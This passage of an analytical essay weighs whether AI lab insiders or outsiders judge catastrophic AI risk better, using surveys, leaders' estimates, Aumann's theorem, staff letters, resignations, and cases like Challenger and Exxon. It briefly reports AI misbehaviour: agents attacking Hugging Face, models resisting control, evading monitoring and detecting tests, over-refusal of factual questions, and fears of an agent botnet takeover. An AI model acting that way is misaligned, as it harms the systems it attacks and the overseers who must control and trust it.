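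METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) had described this problem a year earlier. Measurement of AI's research abilities was improving, but people still disagreed significantly about what the results implied. Some expected automated research to transform the economy, while others doubted the effects would be so dramatic. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who predicted how much AI progress would accelerate and how this would affect society under several hypothetical conditions. The groups were too small to be representative, but asking for predictions before the results exist is a good way to find out whether people disagree about the evidence or about what it means.

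### Other reasons people might move, or stay put

People can also change their minds without learning anything a lab had kept secret. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the case for expecting AI to kill everyone, then answered questions and objections. Of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, 33% raised their estimate of the risk and 7% lowered it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

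Ten experts are too few to generalize from. The audience had also chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the newcomers shifted by about 12 percentage points on average after one persuasive evening. If outsiders become more worried after a lab publishes an alarming report, the cause could be the evidence or their first serious encounter with the argument. Surveying people who already know the arguments would help separate these causes.

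Outsiders may not change their minds after results are published because labs choose what to publish. Anthropic's public account of how much its research had sped up was milder than its private one, so an outsider who read only the public account and kept his old view hadn't rejected what the insiders knew. METR, which read both, came to agree with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. METR is only one evaluator, but it saw much of the private evidence and found a reassuring judgment reasonable.

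Insiders' views can change while outsiders are catching up. Suppose lab staff put the risk at 10% in January because of results that their company publishes in June. By then they have seen newer models and say 20%. Outsiders who rise from 5% to 10% in June now match the staff's January estimate, but a survey that month would find that the gap had grown from 5 to 10 percentage points. To detect this, researchers would need dated estimates from both groups and a record of which results the staff had seen when they gave theirs.

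## Why labs with similar access disagree about the danger

Lab leaders all see unreleased models, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, while Yann LeCun put the chance of catastrophe below 1% when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. This disagreement counts against the idea that seeing unreleased models shows people how dangerous AI is, but only if the leaders have seen much the same evidence and started from much the same assumptions.

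### What the leaders have said

Few lab leaders have attached a probability to their worries. In the table, the statements up to 2023 come from AI Impacts, and both probabilities come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Altman's and Hassabis's recent statements come from The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Zuckerberg's from Mathur (2026), *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, and Wang's from The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*.

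| Leader | Date | Statement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, now at Anthropic | 2017 | He sees no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity | None given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | Things could go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023 | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" | None given |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | "We need to pace the frontier" | None given |
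| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2018 | He is "in the middle" on existential risk | None given |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Amodei's plan "points towards the right path forward" | None given |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | September 2026 | Labs can slow down by themselves when safety requires it | None given |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | November 2026 | It is hard to imagine people controlling an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are | None given |
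| Elon Musk, xAI | By September 2026 | Axios reports his figure without quoting the outcome he meant | Up to 20% |

Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and his employee Evan Hubinger gave a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. These probabilities aren't comparable because things could go that badly without humans going extinct, so the two estimates may be consistent.

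Amodei also objects to treating the risk as a single number. In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the risk depends on what companies and governments do, and that the right choices could make it very small.

If he is right, leaders could agree about the technology and still give very different estimates of the danger. Suppose two of them think AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies build it carelessly, and a 2% chance if they build it carefully. A leader who sees a 60% chance of carelessness should put the total risk at about 25%, while one who sees a 10% chance should put it at about 6%. Neither lab's test results would show which leader is right about how companies will behave.

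### Views older than the models

Some of these disagreements began long before today's models. In 2018, the year after Amodei said that AGI could in principle destroy humanity, LeCun told an interviewer that the desire to take over the world is linked to testosterone, not intelligence. In 2023 he described calls to delay research as "a new wave of obscurantism". His view has hardly changed since. According to iProUP's *El jefe de IA de Meta advierte que la humanidad podría perder* (2026), he wrote on 15 November 2026 that catastrophic scenarios are ridiculous to anyone who understands how the real world works. He expects superintelligent AI to work for people, within safety limits.

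LeCun has left Meta, so loyalty to his employer can't explain why he still thinks this. He now has other interests because he founded his own AI company, but he held the same view before then. Inside knowledge doesn't explain his view well either, because years of access to new models barely changed what he said about them.

Altman's public position has moved more. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. By then he knew far more about frontier models and had far more to lose if the public came to fear AI, so the change could reflect either better knowledge or self-interest.

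### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gives a mathematical argument that honest people shouldn't disagree like this. He considers two people with the same prior, meaning they would give every event the same probability if neither had private evidence. Each then learns something different and works out a new probability for the same event. Aumann proved that if these new probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal.

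Two people's numbers are common knowledge when both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. This requires much more than hearing each other's number.

The two people don't have to show each other their evidence. Suppose two labs both start with a 10% chance that a training method produces dangerous models. Each runs an independent test that gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the method is dangerous and 20% if it isn't.

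1. Lab A gets an alarming result. This is three times as likely if the method is dangerous, so the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.
2. Lab B gets a reassuring result. This is half as likely if the method is dangerous (40% against 80%), so Lab B's estimate falls to about 5%.
3. The labs tell each other their estimates but not their results. Lab B realises that only an alarming result could have taken Lab A to 25%, and Lab A works out Lab B's result in the same way.
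4. Both labs now take account of both results. The odds become 1 to 6, so they agree on about 14%.

In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". But rival AI companies would struggle to treat each other's opinions this way.

Real labs would get stuck at step 3. Lab B could interpret Lab A's 25% only because it knew which test Lab A had run and how reliable the test was. Real labs keep many of their tests secret, as well as the results. Another lab's estimate of 25% could come from strong evidence, weak evidence or a pessimistic temperament.

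Their beliefs aren't common knowledge either. Everybody can know that Amodei said 25% without knowing whether he believes it. Jensen Huang, for example, said in September that AI labs were emphasising security because they planned to sell security products. "Who doesn't want their market to be hysterical about their product?" he asked. Someone who thinks a warning is an advertisement will learn little about the danger from it. Public statements can still help. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from lab employees, partly to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

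The labs' leaders probably don't share a prior. Suppose Lab B had started at 1% instead of 10%. After learning both results, it would reach only 1.5%, while Lab A would still be at 14%. The labs would have the same evidence, understand it equally well and still disagree. The old quotations from Amodei and LeCun suggest something like this has happened.

Aumann's proof also assumes that both people reason correctly from true information. A lab that avoids an accident by luck and concludes that its safeguard worked breaks that assumption, even if it is honest.

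Disagreement between labs is therefore weak evidence of bias, but it should make their leaders less confident. As Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 of disagreement among experts, "If we disagree it means we don't know". A leader who thinks a rival is honest, competent and about as well informed needs a reason to trust his own estimate over the rival's.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

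Labs can share their evidence instead of leaving each other to infer it from a single number. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards to allow the tests.

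Anthropic found that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against some attempts to get around their safety training. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

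Anthropic probably would not have praised o3 if each company had simply wanted to make itself look good. The exercise also let each company find faults that its own tests might have missed. But the models were already public, so the companies were sharing their private testing methods, not their knowledge of unreleased systems. Neither company published estimates of catastrophic risk from before and after the exercise, so nobody can say whether sharing evidence brought their views of that risk closer together.

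### The partial agreement of autumn 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still took different positions on slowing down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, and planned to work on ways to make this possible. The day before Anthropic said this, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Their disagreement about who should decide doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed about the size of the danger.

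On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks. He had since changed his mind because AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

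His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day and said pacing had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions there. The next day he added that companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

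These replies show agreement about what to do, but not necessarily about the risk. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and one who puts it at 25% could both want slower progress.

Zuckerberg disagreed publicly on 15 September. He argued that each lab already has good reasons to be careful, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask and companies face serious liability if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he was still resisting a general slowdown later that month.

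Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree mainly about competition. Amodei fears that it can push companies into a race to the bottom, while Zuckerberg expects any lab that neglects alignment to fall behind. Zuckerberg's argument works best for faults that customers can see. Customers will soon abandon an agent that ignores their instructions, but they may not notice the fault in one that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. Lab access could help someone judge how likely such hidden faults are, but not how customers and courts will respond to visible ones.

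Two months later, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence lab, sounded much more alarmed than Zuckerberg. He wrote on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving and that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control if AI could improve itself without limits. He criticised people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and think the only problem is making it safe. But he didn't call for Amodei's plan, and iProUP notes that he didn't specify any restrictions.

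### Private findings, public events and shared interests

The labs may have agreed because several of them had privately found the same thing. This is plausible for Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's later assessment, based on Anthropic's internal records, supported Amodei's claim that research there had sped up. OpenAI had been discussing pacing before his essay came out, and in August it had paused some training of its latest models for about two weeks, a bigger sacrifice than writing a supportive post. OpenAI's loss figures, which Jakub Pachocki released in November, also showed unusually fast improvement. There is much less evidence for the other companies, because neither Musk nor Hassabis cited any internal results in his reply.

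Public events explain the timing better. Amodei's essay appeared 17 days after OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on the Hugging Face attack, and he asked every frontier lab to act as if the attack had happened to it. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views by the time of the Axios article. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that these events made people likely to take Amodei's worries seriously.

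Wang's warning relied even more clearly on public evidence. He runs a frontier lab, but his main evidence was the Riemann Hypothesis proof, which a rival had published two days earlier. He may have had private evidence he couldn't discuss, but any outsider could have made the argument he gave. Public events still can't fully explain the disagreement, because Zuckerberg also knew about the Hugging Face attack and drew a different conclusion from it.

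The third possibility is that slowing down suited the companies. Amodei's essay came shortly before a share offering that could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the leading labs' request to relax competition rules "a cartel by any other name".

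This explanation predicts that if a slowdown protects whoever is ahead, Anthropic and OpenAI should support it, while Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta should oppose it. Three of the five companies took the predicted position, about as many as we'd expect by chance. A critic could attribute Musk's support to the data-centre capacity Anthropic buys from him, which International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports, but Anthropic might need less capacity if it slowed down.

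The share offering could have influenced Amodei in either direction, since investors might admire his caution or worry about slower growth. Altman told Fortune on the day the essay came out that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public that year, given safety concerns. OpenAI may not have given up much by waiting, since its finance chief had already told employees that a sale could come as early as 2027.

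All the companies also had a political reason to look responsible. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and calming the public might make such a ban less likely. This could explain why Zuckerberg emphasised Meta's safety work while opposing a slowdown.

Lab leaders' interests are easier to see in the remedies they recommended than in how worried they sounded. Hassabis pointed to a standards body that his own company had proposed. Zuckerberg urged other labs to follow Meta in using most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards self-improving AI. In a follow-up post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang repeated that call and praised Meta's leadership. Such a rule would probably restrict Anthropic more than Meta, because Anthropic relies heavily on Claude for its own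 research.

These leaders may recommend what they already do simply because they believe in it. Amodei's November proposals are harder to explain by self-interest. They include legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and those limits could restrict Anthropic more than most of its rivals, depending on how a law set them.

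## Whether executives and technical staff see the same danger

Disagreements between leaders of different labs are hard to explain because the leaders have different employers, evidence and interests. A disagreement about the danger between an executive and an engineer at the same lab has fewer possible causes, because both can see many of the same results. They still differ in how closely they work with the models, how much they know about the rest of the business and how much they stand to lose.

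### What each explanation predicts

If bias explains insiders' views on AI risk, those views should vary with their financial stakes. A founder with billions of dollars in shares should be calmer than an engineer with a much smaller stake if fear of AI hurts the company, and more alarmed if fear helps sell the product.

If the knowledge explanation is right, views will follow evidence, but it's unclear whose evidence is better. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks in a month and misbehaves badly in 200. A safety researcher reads the logs of all 200, while the chief executive sees a slide giving a failure rate of 0.02%. The researcher may overestimate how common failures are because her job is to find them, and the executive may not realise how cleverly deceptive the worst ones were. But he also knows what rival companies' leaders say in private, how much money there is for safety work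 and whether officials plan to act, all of which matter for the later steps in Carlsmith's estimate.

Executives and technical staff can disagree widely about risk, as NASA's managers and engineers did about the space shuttle, but the size of the disagreement doesn't show who is right. It would be more useful to know whether the gap shrinks when they share information. If they disagree because they know different things, their estimates should move closer together after a chief executive spends a week reading logs and a researcher sits in on the executive's meetings with officials.

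### The 2024 letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks included a loss of control that could end in human extinction, and that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked the companies to stop retaliating against staff who criticised them over risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They wanted staff to be free to raise their concerns publicly until such a channel existed.

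Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI. Four still did, and all four signed anonymously. The only current employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and none of those named was an executive. The letter shows that some staff were worried and thought it risky to say so, so public statements from that period probably understate how worried current staff were. It doesn't show how common the worry was, because an industry this large could have 13 people willing to sign even if few others agreed with them.

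### The July 2026 letter

Two years later, executives and staff together signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned of "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow progress deliberately. A copy of the list from 28 July 2026, the day it came out, has 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named. The technology blogger Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

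The letter's senior signatories include Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman isn't among the senior names at the top of the list, but he said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

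Executives and staff both agreed to the letter's request, which looks like evidence that they see the same danger, but the request was fairly modest. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down later, though CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the letter as a call to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause.

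The wording also let people with very different risk estimates sign. Nate Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break out of test environments or machines that wipe out humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the letter is deliberately ambiguous, but thinks this was the right choice because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

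The comments that some signatories added show more of the range of views. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down if humanity is "to survive". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an international slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, Vie McCoy, supported the letter but was "not in favor of stopping". Zhao, the most senior of the four, wrote of "unprecedented social and safety risks" and the need for responsibility, without mentioning survival. He may be less worried than Gao, or he may choose his words more carefully because people treat a chief scientist's comments as his company's. When *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatories, only 76 had left comments, and those with the strongest feelings were probably the most likely to do so.

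### Who signs what

Andrew Trask, whose count Zvi quotes, compared the number of signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn, a professional networking site:

| Employer | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough. Some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind, and Anthropic's include a recruiter and an account executive, so not all of them are technical staff. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, found the letter too weak or never seen it. Zvi notes that a much larger share of the best-known people signed, but suspects that the organisers concentrated on them.

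Anthropic's share is three times OpenAI's. Its staff may be more worried, but signing was also less risky for them, even for those who were calm, because their chief executive had signed. The four OpenAI employees who signed in 2024 thought they were taking a real risk, so each of their signatures is stronger evidence of worry than one from Anthropic in 2026.

About 90% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in November 2023 threatening mass resignation after the board fired Altman, according to a forum comment, *~700 out of ~770 OpenAI employees have signed the letter*. Among the researchers who wrote a paper on understanding what happens inside language models, only five of the nine still at OpenAI had signed, according to the same discussion. If each had been as likely to sign as the average employee, the chance of so few signatures would be less than 1%. Perhaps safety researchers were less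 loyal to Altman, but nine people who worked on one paper can't represent them all, and supporting a chief executive isn't the same as thinking AI is safe.

Executives seem more willing to sign some kinds of statement than others. In May 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed a sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But Altman had criticised an earlier letter asking for a pause, according to Fortune (2023). Executives also signed in 2026, when the request went to the government. No executive signed the 2024 letter, which asked the companies to give up some of their power over their own staff. The bias explanation would predict this pattern, though an executive who agreed with the 2024 letter could have changed the company's rules instead of signing.

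### "Out of touch"

The agreement of July 2026 didn't last, at least for some staff. In Mills's Axios report of 24 November, which also described unreleased models that resisted control, employees said they feared their leaders would put profit before safety. They felt that executives had "become out of touch with the severity of safety risks", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. IBTimes UK notes that the Axios report neither names these employees nor includes an executive's response.

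Executives had sounded worried that autumn. Pachocki wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale. That is weaker evidence, because investors can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to include it whatever its leaders believed.

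The staff could still be right, because an executive can fear superintelligence in general and not know how badly last week's tests went. A lab could check this by asking both groups how often its newest model evaded monitoring in the past month and comparing their answers with the records. If the executives guessed far too low, they would be out of touch, but more information could fix that. If they knew the correct figure and still wanted to release the model, the disagreement would be about what the figure implies or how much risk is acceptable.

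### What researchers say off the record

Interviews can reach people who wouldn't sign a letter. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, has held hour-long interviews with researchers at frontier labs about their broad views on AI. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them, whatever their politics, said that they had no idea, that it was a scary time and that there might not be many jobs left.

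That answer is awkward for an industry that wants to be popular, and the researchers had little reason to exaggerate to Sun, who had promised not to quote them by name. But the answer concerns jobs rather than catastrophe, and Sun chose her interviewees from among friends, acquaintances and strangers. She hasn't published comparable interviews with executives.

She also gives a reason staff might hide their worry from each other. In Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become an insult for people who seem pessimistic and opposed to progress. A young researcher who wants her colleagues' respect may therefore avoid safety work, or sound calmer than she is. Sun thinks this is less of a problem in technical safety research, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm.

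A few influential people told her they were indifferent to whether humans stay in control, or even preferred that AI systems take over. She doesn't think this view is common inside the labs, but it could lower the probability someone gives to the last of Carlsmith's steps, regardless of what they have seen of the models.

### People who leave

Someone who leaves a lab keeps most of what she knows, at least for a few months, but loses her salary and sometimes her shares. If those interests had biased her, her views should change after she leaves. She should become more worried if she had been playing the danger down, and less if she had been exaggerating it.

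Leaving Google seems to have affected how freely Hinton could speak more than it affected his views. In March 2023, while he still worked there, he told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He left that spring, and Fortune reports that he had held back from criticising any company while Google employed him. He has since put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios. He was 75 and already famous, so he probably had less to lose by resigning than a younger researcher would have had.

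Daniel Kokotajlo expected to give up much more. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it wouldn't take the shares back. He had worked on AI risk before he joined, so the job can't have created his concern. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* quotes him as saying, after he left, that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. The article argues that he and other safety staff left because they distrusted how the company worked, not because they had seen a secret breakthrough.

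Kokotajlo now has a reputation for predicting disaster, which gives him a reason to remain alarmed. But Zvi reports that Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic about how humanity will handle AI after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, which suggests that this incentive doesn't completely determine his views.

In the most recent case, Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee in July 2026. In September he resigned and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he also stood to lose money if his warning damaged that company. He is therefore unlikely to have been trying to raise the value of either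 one.

It is less clear what he knew. He worked on pretraining, and he told Mills that models detecting when they are being tested is "just a daily fact" of working with them. But he also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals. He feared competition would push it to do so later, and outsiders can judge that prediction nearly as well as he can. He also told CNN that today's models pose no risk of extinction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

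Coxon's best inside information was about his colleagues. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*. If so, outsiders who compare public statements will think executives are calmer than they are. Coxon also thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes while many at OpenAI did not, so the two companies may differ more than executives and staff do within either one.

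None of the three is known to have decided after leaving that the danger was exaggerated, but a former employee who did probably wouldn't make the news. People also leave for mixed reasons. One Anthropic researcher left in February 2026 partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

More importantly, worry can cause people to leave. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees are very worried. In one year, 20 of them leave, along with 45 of the other 900. Nobody has changed their mind, yet 31% of the leavers are very worried, compared with 9% of those who remain. Comparing the two groups would make it seem that leaving had helped people see the danger, or that staying had kept them from seeing it. Following the same people over time would avoid this mistake, but all three of these men were worried before they left, and none had published a probability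 to compare with a later one.

### People who stay

Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan for keeping superintelligence aligned and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Although he has a salary and presumably shares to protect, his estimate of more than 10% within a decade is as alarming as most of what former employees say. If his interests affect his judgment, they are more likely to affect his opinion of his employer than his estimate of the danger.

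He and Coxon disagree mainly about whether a worried person should help build the technology. Coxon says people at Anthropic believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build it first. That belief allows someone to accept a frightening estimate and keep his job, so it deserves more suspicion than the estimate. But it could still be correct, and Coxon, having resigned, now has a motive to think it's wrong.

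People who move from one lab to another still share the industry's interests, but the move changes which company they find awkward to criticise. Jan Leike helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence until May 2024, when he resigned and said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic soon afterwards and signed *Pacing the Frontier* while working there.

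Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. Axios quotes him as expecting that if superintelligence is built without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it". He now has access to far more of the company's private information and a new reason to defend its decisions. A drop in his concern over the next few years would be much more credible if he could point to results that would also reassure someone outside the company.

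## What past technologies show about insiders and outsiders

Nobody can yet check who is right about an AI catastrophe, but people have had similar arguments about older technologies, and in some cases we now know what happened. These cases also show that insiders can mislead the public either because they are mistaken about the danger or because they know the truth and say something else. Giving insiders better information can correct their mistakes, but it doesn't stop them from misleading people deliberately.

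### The space shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

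Two of the 135 shuttle flights ended in disaster. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights is about 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure. NASA changed the design along the way, so the risk was not constant, but that figure was clearly far too low.

They could have known this beforehand, because a range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for a mature rocket, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable even with special care. NASA officials objected that those earlier rockets were uncrewed, and that with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should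 be.

Flights that had returned with damaged seals also reassured managers. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which seals failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seal to a bridge beam cracked a third of the way through. The engineers hadn't designed the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

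The estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, are less well known:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

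The people who built the engines were much less worried than the NASA engineers who oversaw them, and the outsider was the most worried. This order would be expected if insiders were biased. However, no main engine ever destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, which would be likely if the risk per flight were 1 in 300 and almost certain if it were 1 in 100,000. The managers' estimate was badly wrong for the shuttle as a whole, but the flight record can't show that it was wrong for the engines.

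Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence but didn't choose between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. The second explanation fits MacKenzie's certainty trough better, since the managers relied on evidence they hadn't produced. The comparison also favours the engineers because Feynman interviewed them after the accident, when a high estimate of the risk was easier to give. But on the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them.

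Some people at NASA avoided fooling themselves. Feynman thought the shuttle's flight software was of the highest quality, partly because a separate group tested it the way a suspicious customer would.

### Exxon's climate projections

It is unclear whether the managers at NASA believed what they said. It is clearer what insiders believed at the oil company Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999, because its scientists wrote down how much they expected fossil fuels to warm the planet. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, collected every such projection they could find from 1977 to 2003 in internal memos and published papers. They found 16, and company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academics.

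Between 63% and 83% of the projections by Exxon's scientists were consistent with the warming that followed, depending on the method of comparison. Their average was 0.20 °C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 °C for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Exxon's scientists were therefore no more accurate than outsiders. They were not secretly ahead of other climate scientists, and they published some of their work in journals.

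Exxon's public statements differed from its scientists' projections. In 1982 the company circulated one of the projections widely among its managers. An internal memo of 1988 set out a strategy of emphasising "the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody understood climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. The company's scientists had been making predictions for more than 20 years, with error margins only slightly wider than those of academics (21% against 16%). They had always predicted that people would cause some warming, and in internal reports they expected the human effect to become detectable within five years of 2000. An international panel of climate scientists announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect, but in 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying that uncertainty limited what anyone could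 determine.

The error was mainly in what the company said publicly, and it had an obvious interest in selling oil. Raymond may still have sincerely doubted his own scientists, since no memo can show what he thought. A news report, *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, quotes a defence that the company's understanding had developed alongside the wider scientific community's. That agrees with what Supran and colleagues found, but it makes the public statements harder to excuse.

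Supran and colleagues aren't neutral either. Two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against investing in them, and the paper's grant note lists the Rockefeller Family Fund. Their motives matter less than an AI forecaster's would, because anyone can compare the old graphs with the temperature record.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford attached genes from a gut bacterium to the DNA of a monkey virus. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague named Robert Pollack worried before Berg published that such work could put laboratory staff at risk. In July 1974 Berg and other American scientists asked researchers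 everywhere to stop certain experiments. They feared that harmless microbes might start to resist antibiotics, make toxins or cause cancer. Everyone complied, and the following February scientists from around the world met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules.

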